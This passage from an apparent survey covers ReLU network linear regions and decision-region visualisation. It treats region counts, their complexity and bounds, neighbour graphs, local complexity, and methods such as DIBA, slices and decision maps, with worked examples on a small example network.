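Most networks have too many regions to draw, and a slice shows only some of them. Researchers therefore also describe partitions with numbers, such as the number of regions, the number of neighbours each region has, and the density of boundaries around the data. These numbers depend on how a region is defined.

### What counts as a region

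The example network has seven activation regions but only four linear regions, because the four activation regions where c is off form a single linear region. Hanin and Rolnick point out that regions can merge in this way when a whole layer is off, which happens here whenever c is off because c is the only unit in its layer. They also proved that most activation regions normally lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are usually close.

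Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a region in the literature. The table applies them to four small networks:

- A is the example network.
- B is their own network with six hidden units, which computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)).
- C computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).
- D has one input and computes max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

| Definition | What counts as one region | A | B | C | D |
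|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with one pattern | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Proper activation region | the same, but only if it has the full dimension of the input space | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Convex region | a convex piece with one affine output, using as few pieces as possible | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Open connected region | a connected piece with one affine output, without its edges | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
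| Closed connected region | the same, with its edges | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Affine region | all inputs with one affine output, connected or not | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The second definition leaves out B's two half-lines, which have no area. B's output has three affine pieces, but one of them is not convex, so the convex definition splits it in two. C's output is zero in two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. The quadrants count as one region if regions include their edges, and as two otherwise. D's output is zero below 0 and above 2, and these two intervals are one region only under the last definition.

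Stargalla and colleagues proved that, for any network, the number of regions never increases from one row to the next. The first two definitions depend on the network's units, and the other four only on the function it computes. Confusing the definitions has led to small errors. For example, one published algorithm was meant to find closed connected regions by merging activation regions that touch and have the same affine output. But a closed connected region can also include a line that runs through another region, and the algorithm misses such lines. From here on, "linear region" means an open connected region.

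### Why counting is hard

For a network with one hidden layer, a program can quickly determine whether there is more than one region. But Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

With two hidden layers, it is hard even to tell whether a network has more than one linear region. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Take the formula "x₁ is false, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is true", with 0 for false and 1 for true. Let d₁ be the distance from x₁ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and let d₂ be the same for x₂. The network computes

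max(0, 1/3 − d₁ − d₂ − max(0, x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂))

The last two terms are penalties for breaking the two parts of the formula. At (0, 1), which satisfies both parts, the output is 1/3. At (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), a penalty of 1 brings the output down to zero, and d₁ and d₂ keep it at zero away from the four corners. The output is therefore flat except for a small bump around (0, 1). If the formula had no solution, there would be no bump and the network would have a single linear region. So if we could quickly tell whether a network has one linear region or several, we could also quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

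Under the same kind of assumption, no fast algorithm can even estimate the number of linear regions in some deeper networks to within an exponential factor. The proof also implies that no fast algorithm can always tell whether two networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function. These are worst-case results, and the difficulty comes from having many inputs.

### The largest possible number

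For one hidden layer there is a simple formula, provided the boundaries are in general position. In a plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. The nth line crosses the n − 1 earlier ones, which cut it into n pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Starting from a single region, n lines therefore give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes give

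1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If n is much larger than d, this is about nᵈ/d!. If n is no larger than d, it is exactly 2ⁿ, so every conceivable pattern occurs. A layer of 100 units connected to the 784 pixels of an MNIST image normally has all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. A plane through the same space shows at most 5,051 of them.

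Deeper networks can have many more regions for the same number of units, because a layer can fold its input space. Consider two units whose outputs combine to give

t(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. This folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length. Because x and 1 − x give the same t, anything that later layers compute from t appears twice between 0 and 1, the second time in mirror image. If every layer repeats the fold, ten layers with 20 units in total give 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 units gives at most 21.

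Montúfar and colleagues extended this idea to networks with d inputs by folding along each input separately. For L layers of n units each, with n at least d, they proved that the maximum number of linear regions is at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) × (1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d))

where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. A network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units can therefore have at least 34,668,544 linear regions, compared with 4,657 for a single layer of 96 units.

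### The typical number

Few networks come near this maximum. Montúfar and colleagues note that a network with many regions keeps them if its parameters change slightly, so such networks are not isolated cases, but the change may have to be tiny. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the parameters of a similar folding network, and most of its linear pieces disappeared.

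In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick proved a limit on the average number of regions when the weights and biases are random. In a large enough cube of a d-dimensional input space, a network with N units has on average at most

(TN)ᵈ/d!

activation regions per unit of volume, if N is at least d. The constant T depends on how steep the pre-activations are and how widely the biases vary, but the formula has no separate term for depth.

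Along a line through the input space, a new region begins wherever some unit's pre-activation passes through zero. One unit can create many regions only if its pre-activation rises and falls repeatedly and its bias places zero within those swings. With random parameters this is unlikely, so each unit adds only a few regions. In a plane, the units' bent boundaries then behave much like straight lines, most pairs of which cross once, so N units give about N²/2 regions.

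Hanin and Rolnick tested this on fully connected networks of various shapes while they learned to recognise MNIST digits. They counted the regions in whole planes, each passing through the origin and two training images, and averaged over five planes in each of ten training runs. For a network with N units, the count began at about N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. It dipped slightly early in training and then recovered.

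They also tried to increase the number of regions by training a network with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for points in a plane. The network started with about 4,600 regions, as predicted. The number rose during training, and rose more when there were more points to memorise, but only by a small factor. It never approached the 34 million that the folding construction allows.

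Gaines and Bi provide further evidence, although they were studying how regions border one another. They listed every region of small networks trained to separate three clusters of points. The table compares their averages for four-input networks with the formula for a single layer of the same total size.

| Total units | Layers × width | Regions found | Single-layer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 × 16 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
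| 16 | 2 × 8 | 2,245 | 2,517 |
| 16 | 4 × 4 | 448 | 2,517 |
| 32 | 2 × 16 | 42,243 | 41,449 |
| 32 | 4 × 8 | 35,767 | 41,449 |
| 64 | 4 × 16 | 624,000 | 679,121 |

The formula is close even for deep networks when layers have 8 or 16 units, but depth greatly reduces the number of regions when layers have 4.

Hanin and Rolnick's theorem excludes networks whose units share weights, such as convolutional ones, and its assumptions may fail during training. It is also uninformative about the full MNIST space for small networks, because with 60 units and 784 inputs its upper bound is 2⁶⁰ regions per unit of volume, which is the number of conceivable patterns. The claim that trained networks have few regions is therefore based on slices and on networks with few inputs.

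Their other paper also measured how far random points are from the nearest boundary. For the MNIST networks it tested, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. With N = 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008, where black and white pixels normally differ by about 1. The distance grew early in training and shrank later. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that the network first learns general patterns and then fits individual images, but they call this speculation.

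### Which regions are neighbours

Two partitions can have the same number of regions in different arrangements. Gaines and Bi describe the arrangement with a graph that has a node for each region and a link between any two that share a side. The example network's graph has seven nodes and nine links. Four regions have three neighbours and the other three have two, so the average number of neighbours is 18/7, or about 2.57.

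This is below Gaines and Bi's limit of twice the number of inputs, although their theorem does not strictly cover the example network. The theorem assumes that no two pieces of boundary are parallel, but part of c's boundary (on the line x₁ = 1) is parallel to a's boundary (x₁ = 0).

In two dimensions, regions have at most four neighbours on average, which can be shown by adding the units' boundaries one at a time. Each piece of a new boundary splits one region in two and forms one new shared side. Each point where the new boundary crosses an older one also cuts an existing side in two. A boundary never has more crossing points than pieces, so each new region adds at most two sides, and each side is shared by two regions. In the example network, a and b give four regions and four shared sides. The boundary of c has three pieces and two crossing points, so adding it gives seven regions and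 nine sides.

In the trained networks with four inputs, the average ranged from 4.00 for the smallest network to 7.85 for the largest, just under the limit of 8. The average therefore gives little information about what a large network has learned.

The number of steps between regions varies more. In the example network, no two regions are more than three steps apart. Gaines and Bi proved that the greatest distance is at most (m + 1)^ℓ for a network with ℓ layers of at most m units, however many inputs it has. In networks with three layers of 16 units, increasing the inputs from four to five raised the number of regions from about 223,000 to 1.78 million, but the greatest distance stayed at about 57 steps.

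They recommend this distance over the simpler method of counting the units whose on or off state differs between two patterns. For example, a unit whose pre-activation is |x₁| − 1 is on at both x₁ = −2 and x₁ = 2. Comparing the patterns would show no difference for this unit, although the path between the two points crosses its boundary twice.

Regions that contained training data tended to have more neighbours than other regions, often more than 2d. Gaines and Bi could not fully explain this. Part of the reason may be that large regions are more likely to contain a data point and may also have more sides. For two of the three datasets, there were too many regions to list, so the comparison used the first eight million that a search reached from one starting point, and these may not be typical.

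### Boundaries near data points

The total number of regions includes many that no realistic input ever reaches. Local complexity, a measure that Humayun and colleagues proposed in 2024, covers only the surroundings of a given input. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, describe the calculation:

1. Choose an input x, a small distance r and several directions at right angles to each other.
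2. Move from x by r forwards and backwards in each direction. The resulting points are the corners of a small diamond around x.
3. Run all the corners through the network.
4. Count every unit whose pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others.

For the input (0.5, 0.25) in the example network, with r = 0.3, the corners are (0.8, 0.25), (0.2, 0.25), (0.5, 0.55) and (0.5, −0.05). Unit a is on at all four, b is off only at the last, and c is on only at the first and third. Two units, b and c, differ between corners, so the local complexity is 2. With r = 0.1, no unit differs between corners and the local complexity is 0, so results for different values of r are not comparable.

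The calculation takes only a few runs of the network, but it is approximate. It detects any flat boundary that cuts through the diamond, because such a boundary always separates some of the corners, but it can miss a bent boundary that enters and leaves between two corners or forms a small loop inside the diamond. The measure also counts units rather than regions. Two boundaries can divide the diamond into three regions or four, depending on whether they cross inside it.

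According to Fahradyan and colleagues, Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity around the data falls, rises and then falls again during training. During the second fall, the networks became better at resisting adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to make the network give a wrong answer. This often happened long after accuracy on ordinary inputs had levelled off.

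Fahradyan and colleagues think that massive activations cause this second fall. These are a handful of values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest, and researchers first noticed them in language models. The distance from a layer's input x to the boundary of one of its units is

|w·x + b| / |w|

where w is the unit's weight vector and |w| its length. If one entry of x is huge and the weight on it is not too small, this distance is large, so the input is far from the boundary. Fahradyan and colleagues proved that a large enough entry keeps an input away from every boundary, for fully connected networks in which the other values and weights do not cancel its effect.

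To test whether massive activations are the cause, they set the largest values to zero in three trained transformers.

| Network | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by an attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 71.9% → 59.4% | 39.8% → 21.9% | 47.6 → 62.0 |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | 63.5% → 26.0% | 59.4% → 2.0% | 11.7 → 43.1 |
| Pythia 160M, a language model | 41.2% → 21.1% | 6.6% → 1.0% | 2,483 → 3,256 |

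Setting the same number of randomly chosen values to zero made little difference. This supports the idea that massive activations keep boundaries away from the data, but it is a weak control. Most values are small, so removing a random selection hardly changes the next layer's input. A better control would change that input as much as removing the massive activations does, but by other means. The drop in accuracy also shows that removing the massive activations damaged the networks in general, which could itself have made them less resistant to attacks.

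In the larger Pythia 1.4B, local complexity fell during training at about the same time as massive activations appeared and resistance to attacks improved. The proof leaves out attention and normalisation layers, so it does not cover this model. Normalisation matters especially because it rescales the values a layer receives.

Muthivhi and van Zyl used region counts to detect collapse, a failure in which a network learns to give nearly the same output for every image. They provoked it in SimSiam, a method for learning from images without labels, by removing a component that normally prevents it. By about step 150 of training, the slice they examined had about 5% of its original regions. The usual warning sign, the standard deviation of the network's outputs, began its steady decline only at about step 400. However, the standard deviation never rose above 0.02, so someone who knew its normal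 value might have noticed the problem earlier.

They also measured the shapes of regions, but these results are harder to use. They scored elongation by comparing the width and height of the smallest upright rectangle around each region. A long, thin region along a diagonal fits in a square, so it gets the same score as a circle. The average number of sides was between 3.52 and 3.57 for every training method on MNIST, but in a slice this average can hardly fall outside the range from three to four.

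### Merging regions into readable groups

In the example network, merging the activation regions with the same output reduces seven regions to four without losing anything. Exact merging helps much less in large networks, where most regions have different affine functions. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, merge regions approximately:

1. They train a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original deep network. The student has fewer regions and shorter activation patterns.
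2. They run the training data through the student and sort the activation patterns into a chosen number of groups. Each group combines many activation regions.
3. They fit a linear model to the data in each group. The prediction for a new input is a weighted average of these models, usually dominated by one.
4. They fit another simple model that predicts an input's group from its features, to explain why the input belongs there.

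On artificial data with five known linear pieces, REALM's groups followed the true borders more closely than those of two earlier methods, which grouped the values of hidden units instead of their on and off states. On three tabular datasets, REALM predicted better than the other interpretable models tested, but not as well as standard neural networks.

Some of the groups have a recognisable theme. For MNIST, they separate styles of handwriting, such as strongly slanted 1s from thin upright ones. For a set of small photographs, one group contains close-ups of dogs' heads and another contains dogs seen from the side. Cheng and colleagues identified these themes themselves by looking at the images, and did not test whether other people saw them too.

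The groups describe the student's partition, and the student can give similar answers to the original network while dividing the input space quite differently. For photographs, the linear models also work on features that the student has learned, so a reader still has to find out what those features mean. The number of groups is also a compromise. REALM used 150 groups for a dataset of Californian house prices, far fewer than the number of regions but still a lot to read.

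### Do regions carry meaning?

Black and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed using polytopes (their name for activation regions), or groups of them, as the basic parts of an explanation. Single units are often polysemantic, and the effect of moving in a given direction is constant within a region but can change when an input crosses a boundary. Black and colleagues also reported that, in image classifiers and language models, the density of boundaries reflected differences in meaning.

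The number of regions is a poor measure of what a network has learned. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments on images of digits, networks had nearly as many regions before training as after it. Networks that memorised random labels had slightly more, although those labels contained nothing meaningful to learn. In Muthivhi and van Zyl's tests on images of clothing, an ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions in a slice of the input space and was 80.1% accurate. A network trained with triplet loss had about half as many, 41,413, and was 82.0% accurate.

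Even a complete drawing of the regions can leave out how the network uses them. In the example network, changing the output from c − 0.5 to 0.5 − c would change neither the drawing nor c's response plot.

A count also gives every boundary the same weight, although some matter much more than others. Much of a's boundary, for instance, separates regions with identical outputs. Weighting each boundary by how much the output's slope changes there would be more informative.

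The density of boundaries is more promising than the total, because it can differ between important and unimportant parts of the input space. But two images from different classes are usually farther apart than two from the same class, so a straight path between them would cross more boundaries even if the boundaries were evenly spread. A fair comparison therefore has to count crossings per unit of distance.

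*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* tries to read explanations directly from single regions. To explain why an input belongs to its class, the method lists the inequalities that define the input's region and the part of that region assigned to the class, then removes any that follow from the others. For the input (0.5, 0.25) in the example network, this gives x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Every input that satisfies these conditions is in class 0, but the conditions are stricter than necessary, since the input (−5, 0.25) breaks the first one and is also in class 0.

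To explain why the input is not in class 1, the method looks for a region with a similar pattern that contains inputs from class 1, then reports the inequalities that differ. Here it would find the region where all three units are on and report that x₁ + x₂ is not greater than 1. Raising the sum to 1.2 would satisfy that inequality but would not change the class, because class 1 in that region requires a sum above 1.5.

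The explanations are, in the paper's own words, "arguably not very satisfying", because they contain so many complicated inequalities. With 784 inputs, a single inequality can have 784 terms. Grouping regions makes the explanations shorter, but their meaning then depends on the choice of groups.

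## Drawing decision regions

Many boundaries between activation regions make no difference to an input's class. A drawing of the decision regions leaves those boundaries out.

### How decision regions differ from activation regions

The example network assigns an input to class 1 when c − 0.5 is positive, which happens when a + b is greater than 1.5, so its decision boundary is a + b = 1.5. In the plane of x₁ and x₂, this boundary has the same three-piece shape as c's but lies farther out, with corners at (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0).

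The network has seven activation regions but only two decision regions. Class 0 covers all four activation regions where c is off, plus a strip of each of the other three. The decision boundary cuts through those three regions without following any unit's boundary, although it bends where it crosses the boundaries of a and b.

Either drawing can change while the other stays the same. If the output's bias changes from −0.5 to −2, the decision boundary moves to a + b = 3, but the activation regions do not change. If c's bias changes from −1 to −1.2 and the output's bias from −0.5 to −0.3, c's boundary moves to a + b = 1.2, but the decision boundary stays at a + b = 1.5.

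With more than two classes, the decision boundary is where the two highest scores are equal. For ReLU networks, Humayun and colleagues' program SplineCam computes this boundary exactly within a slice. For other classifiers with two inputs, a grid of points is enough to draw it. With more inputs, the main difficulty is choosing which points to draw.

### Exact regions for threshold networks

Melnik and Pollack (1999) avoided this choice by computing the regions in the full input space. Their Decision Intersection Boundary Algorithm (DIBA) applies to networks whose units output only 0 or 1. In such a network, the class can change only where a first-layer unit switches, so the decision boundary consists entirely of pieces of first-layer hyperplanes. DIBA takes the network's weights and the limits of the input space, and works in two parts:

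1. It finds all the corners where the hyperplanes cross, and the line segments between them. To do this, it repeatedly projects hyperplanes onto each other, which lowers the number of dimensions each time.
2. It tests each corner and segment, and keeps those where every hyperplane involved separates two classes somewhere close by.

Suppose a, b and c in the example network output 1 when their pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. The boundaries of a and b cross at the origin, which divides them into four half-lines. Unit c is on only when a and b are both on, so class 1 is the upper right quadrant. DIBA keeps the two half-lines that border this quadrant and discards the other two. The result is exact for the threshold network, but the ReLU network's class 1 region is L-shaped, so replacing its units with threshold units would be a poor approximation. Melnik and Pollack made this replacement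 for sigmoid units, which are much closer to thresholds.

One of their networks had 80 hidden units and learned to tell whether a point was inside a circle of radius 1. Near the origin, DIBA showed a many-sided, nearly circular region. Zooming out revealed more regions classified as "inside", at least 50 units away. The corners of these regions lie where the units' lines cross, and two nearly parallel lines can cross far away. For example, lines that are 1 unit apart near the circle and differ in direction by one degree cross about 57 units away. The training data had no points there to correct the mistake. Because DIBA had replaced the sigmoids, running the original network on a few points from each distant region would show whether it makes the same error.

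Another network, with 40 hidden units, predicted whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise or fall in the next month. Its three inputs were the index's latest change and two differences between interest rates. It was right for more than 80% of its training data, which covered 1953 to 1994. DIBA found 28 decision regions in the part of the input space that contained the data. All but five fitted inside boxes with a volume of less than 1, and one stretched across the whole space. Melnik and Pollack cut that large region into 23 pieces with three planes, which would divide a convex shape into at most eight. They concluded from the picture that the network had formed small, irregular regions around scattered data points and would probably do badly on new months, but they did not test it on later data.

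Melnik and Pollack also used DIBA to study solutions that training fails to find. A network with eight hidden units can form nine separate square regions if someone chooses its weights by hand. When they trained 200 such networks on 1,000 points from this pattern, the best one formed six of the nine regions.

DIBA took less than ten seconds on a Pentium II to analyse each network presented, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Eighty lines in a plane cross at up to 3,160 points, and 80 hyperplanes in ten dimensions meet at up to 1.6 trillion points.

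### Linking data points

Melnik (2002), in *Decision Region Connectivity Analysis*, avoided this cost by studying how data points are connected instead of computing the regions' shapes. The method only needs to run the model, so it works for any classifier with decision regions. Aupetit (2003), in *High-dimensional labeled data analysis with Gabriel graphs*, describes its central step, which leads to this procedure:

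1. Take two data points that the model assigns to the same class.
2. Run the model on a series of points along the straight line between them.
3. Link the two data points if every point on the line gets the same class as they do.
4. Repeat for other pairs. Each connected group of data points then stands for one decision region.

The example network assigns the inputs (2, −2), (2, 2) and (−2, 2) to class 1. The line from (2, −2) to (−2, 2) passes through the origin, which is in class 0, so these two inputs are not linked. But both are linked to (2, 2), so all three belong to one group. The missing link also shows that the region is not convex.

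If the dataset did not include (2, 2), the method would count two regions for class 1 instead of one. With too few data points, the method can therefore count one region as several. It can also count separate regions as one if it tests too few points along each line, because a narrow strip of another class may lie between two tested points. For a ReLU network, a program can prevent this second error by calculating exactly where each line crosses the decision boundary.

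The number of runs depends on the number of data points but not on the number of inputs. If 1,000 points are split equally into ten classes, they form 49,500 pairs within classes. Testing 20 points per pair takes 990,000 runs, whether the input is two numbers or a large photograph. Because the results are graphs, they can also be compared across different kinds of model. *Using graphs to analyze high-dimensional classifiers* (Melnik and Pollack, 2000) compared two types of classifier this way on real data.

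### Slices through three images

A graph shows which data points belong together but not the space around them. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) draws decision regions on flat slices, each passing through three images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For images p, q and r, the first axis of the slice points from p to q, and the second is the part of the step from p to r at right angles to the first. The window extends about a tenth beyond the images in each direction, and the program runs the network on 2,500 points inside it.

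The regions in a slice depend on the three images used to define it. When Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the images before drawing the slices, the regions were large and smooth, with little detail. They proved that a network whose output changes slowly enough with its input gives almost the same output for nearly all images of random pixels. A slice in a random place is therefore likely to miss the structure that training creates near real images. Even in a slice through three photographs, most points are unrealistic blends of the three.

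Somepalli and colleagues trained networks several times from different random weights to find out whether training produces the same regions each time. Their reproducibility score is the share of points in a slice that two networks assign to the same class, averaged over 500 slices. The table gives the score for three training methods: Adam, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and SGD with SAM, an addition that favours weights that can change slightly with little harm to the network's performance. The last column gives accuracy on test images.

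| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

Different convolutional designs, such as ResNet-18 and VGG-19, produced similar regions, and wider versions produced more reproducible ones. The vision transformer, MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network produced regions that differed from those of the convolutional networks and from each other.

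These differences may partly reflect the networks' accuracy rather than their design. Two networks that classify all three images correctly must agree around each of them, which raises their score. The vision transformer was small, with six layers, and its accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 95.3% for ResNet-18. Somepalli and colleagues say the two networks make similar predictions on test images despite their different boundaries, but with these accuracies they must disagree on at least 19.8% of the test images.

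Somepalli and colleagues also used the slices to study double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets wider. They gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, varied the width of ResNet-18, measured by its number of filters, and counted the connected pieces in 1,000 slices for each width. At a width of about 10, where the test error was highest, the number of pieces peaked and agreement between training runs dropped. At the standard width of 64, the regions were smooth again.

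A wide network still gives the mislabelled images their wrong labels. As width increased, the typical distance from these images to the edge of their regions grew while the test error fell. Somepalli and colleagues therefore attribute most of the peak in test error to unnecessary, unstable fragments rather than to the regions around wrong labels.

### One region can look like several

Pieces that look separate in a slice can belong to the same decision region. On the line x₂ = −x₁ in the example network, only one of a and b is on at any point except the origin, so a + b equals |x₁|. The network assigns class 1 where x₁ is less than −1.5 or greater than 1.5, and class 0 in between, so a plot of this line alone would show two pieces of class 1.

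In the plane, the two pieces belong to one region. A path from (2, −2) up to (2, 2) and then left to (−2, 2) never leaves class 1, because a + b is at least 2 all the way. The line crosses the gap between the arms of the L and misses the corner that joins them.

An exact slice can split a region but cannot merge two, because any path within the slice that stays in one class also exists in the full input space. A slice also cannot split a convex region, such as class 0 in the example. Somepalli and colleagues' piece counts may include many false splits, although the increase at a width of 10 still shows that the boundaries in those slices became more complicated.

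A search for a path that stays within one class can show that two particular inputs lie in the same region. According to Somepalli and colleagues, Fawzi and colleagues did this in 2018, using an optimisation procedure to look for a path between any two given points of the same class. In the deep image networks they studied, each class appeared to form a single connected region. Two photographs of the same class may therefore lie in one region even if the straight line between them passes through another class.

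Finding a path is strong evidence that two inputs share a region, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that they don't, because the search may have missed a path. Searches between data points also would not find regions that contain no data, such as the false regions in Melnik and Pollack's circle network. "Connected" here therefore means only that the network's known examples of a class appear to share a region, and the class may still have other regions elsewhere.

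The 2018 study also found that the decision boundary near data points was flat in most directions and curved in only a few. The curved directions were closely related to the small changes that can make a network give a wrong answer. A slice that includes none of these directions could make the boundary look almost straight.

*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* proves that each class's decision region is connected if no hidden layer has more units than the network has inputs and the activation function is leaky ReLU or one of a family of similar functions. Image networks are usually wider than this, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and their decision regions may or may not be connected. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while a first convolutional layer with 64 filters and an output at every pixel has 65,536 units.

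If a class's decision region has separate pieces, the separation must arise before the final layer. In the space of the last hidden layer's outputs, each comparison between two class scores is a linear inequality, so the points where one class scores highest form a convex set. But earlier layers can map separate parts of the input space into this set. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions of ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) computed exact decision boundaries for untrained, fully connected networks and found that wider networks had boundaries with more complex topology, such as the number of separate pieces and holes. Training may remove much of this complexity, so the result does not contradict the evidence from image networks.

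### Maps of a whole dataset

A three-point slice includes only three images from a dataset. Decision maps try to show the whole dataset and the regions around it in one picture. *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure, for a classifier that is already trained:

1. Project the data to points in a plane, using a method that tries to keep similar inputs close together.
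2. Construct an inverse projection, which turns any point in the plane into a synthetic input.
3. Lay a grid of pixels over the plane and apply the inverse projection to each one.
4. Run the classifier on these synthetic inputs and colour each pixel by the resulting class.

Three techniques carry out these steps differently. The Decision Boundary Map (DBM) lets the user choose the projection and its inverse separately. The Supervised Decision Boundary Map (SDBM) trains one network to do both, and uses the class labels to help separate the data. DeepView compares inputs using both their features and the classifier's outputs. This makes it much slower, because the computation grows with the square of the number of data points.

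In each technique, projecting an input onto the map and back may not recover the original input. If the resulting synthetic input has a different class from the original, the original's point lies on a pixel of the wrong colour. One measure of a map's quality is therefore the share of data points that keep their class after this round trip. A stricter test repeats the round trip up to ten times from every pixel to see how long the class stays the same. In the 2023 comparison, none of the three techniques was best on every measure.

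*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) compares ordinary maps with a new type based on Shapley values, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the classifier's output. The new method projects images according to these values instead of their pixels, so images that the classifier treats alike should end up close together. The paper measures how often each map shows data points in the class that the classifier predicts for them. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-4 consists of four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

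| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of ordinary map | Accuracy of Shapley map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The text of the paper gives 95.8% rather than 96.8% for the ordinary MNIST map. For SVHN, the ordinary map was full of small fragments and put three quarters of the images in the wrong class, although the classifier itself was 95.3% accurate. Anyone judging the classifier by this map would think it had failed. For the full CIFAR-10 dataset, early attempts produced maps with less than 20% accuracy, compared with about 10% for random colours.

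The Shapley map was a large improvement for SVHN but not for the other two datasets. It was also slow to compute. An ordinary decision map takes between tens of seconds and tens of minutes, according to Wang, Grosu and Telea, but the SVHN map took about 21 hours. Using a sample of 10,000 images reduced this to about three hours and gave a similar accuracy of 86.2%.

Watkin and colleagues consider the Shapley maps easier to interpret, even where they are less accurate, because their regions are less fragmented. Some of this difference comes from the method, which groups images by how the classifier treats them, so regions that are compact on the map may not be compact in the original input space. For CIFAR-4, the synthetic images did not resemble the originals with either method, so the colours between data points show how the classifier handles images unlike any in the dataset.

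The projection can also mislead by itself. Aupetit studied the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers. He linked two flowers if the ball with them at opposite ends contained no other flower. Each of the three species formed one connected group, although some species appeared to overlap in a flat projection.

### What a decision map covers

Even a map with perfect accuracy at the data points shows only part of the input space. In *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea reduced the Iris data to three measurements to plot the synthetic inputs in three dimensions. They tested six inverse projections, and nearly all the resulting maps covered a single two-dimensional surface, smooth or crumpled, that passed through or near the data. The exception was iLAMP, which produced many disconnected triangles that reached more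 of the space. On high-dimensional data, all six methods still covered essentially two-dimensional structures.

The edges between colours in a map are where this surface crosses the true decision boundary. A crumpled surface can cross a simple boundary many times. The maps from DeepView and iLAMP showed complicated boundaries for logistic regression, even though its boundary between two classes is always flat. DBM and SDBM gave smoother maps, but their surfaces did not come as close to all the data points. Wang and Telea found that smoother surfaces generally approximated the data less well. They recommend DBM, SDBM or a method based on radial basis functions, whose surface was smooth and passed exactly through every data point.

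The example network shows how the surface affects the number of pieces. Suppose the data are (2, −2), (2, 2) and (−2, 2), and the map has one dimension instead of two. An inverse projection that passes through all three points in that order can stay in class 1, so the map has one colour. A smoother inverse projection that runs straight from (2, −2) to (−2, 2) crosses class 0, so the map shows class 1 in two pieces.

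This affects how to interpret Watkin and colleagues' SVHN map, which showed the digit 3 in three separate regions, for light, grey and dark digits. The regions are separate on the map's surface but may be connected elsewhere in the input space. The map was still useful because it suggested that the classifier treated some digits differently depending on their brightness. Watkin and colleagues then trained a network on images with an edge filter applied only to the 3s and 7s, and accuracy rose by 1.3%. How they tested this network matters, because if they also filtered only the 3s and 7s in the test images, the filter itself would have revealed which images belonged to those two classes.

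### Plotting the network's outputs

Another option is to plot the data by the network's outputs, without drawing the input space at all. Duch, in *Coloring black boxes*, gives each class a corner of a regular polygon. If the corners are V₁ to V_K, the centre is S, and the outputs o₁ to o_K are between 0 and 1, an input appears at

P = S + o₁(V₁ − S) + o₂(V₂ − S) + … + o_K(V_K − S)

With three classes, outputs of 1, 0 and 0 put the input at the first corner. Outputs of 0, 0 and 0 put it at the centre, as do outputs of 1, 1 and 1, so an input that the network assigns to no class appears at the same point as one that it assigns to all three. If the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, this ambiguity disappears for three classes but returns for four, because outputs at opposite corners can cancel each other.

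Duch trained small networks to identify the grape variety of 178 Italian wines from 13 chemical and visual measurements. Two networks, each with three hidden units, made no errors on the training data, but their plots looked different. In the second network's plot, a few wines from two of the varieties were isolated from the rest. This network did clearly worse on test data because it misclassified several wines that resembled the isolated ones. Duch does not give error rates, so the example shows that two networks with perfect training scores can perform differently on new data, but not how reliably a plot predicts this.

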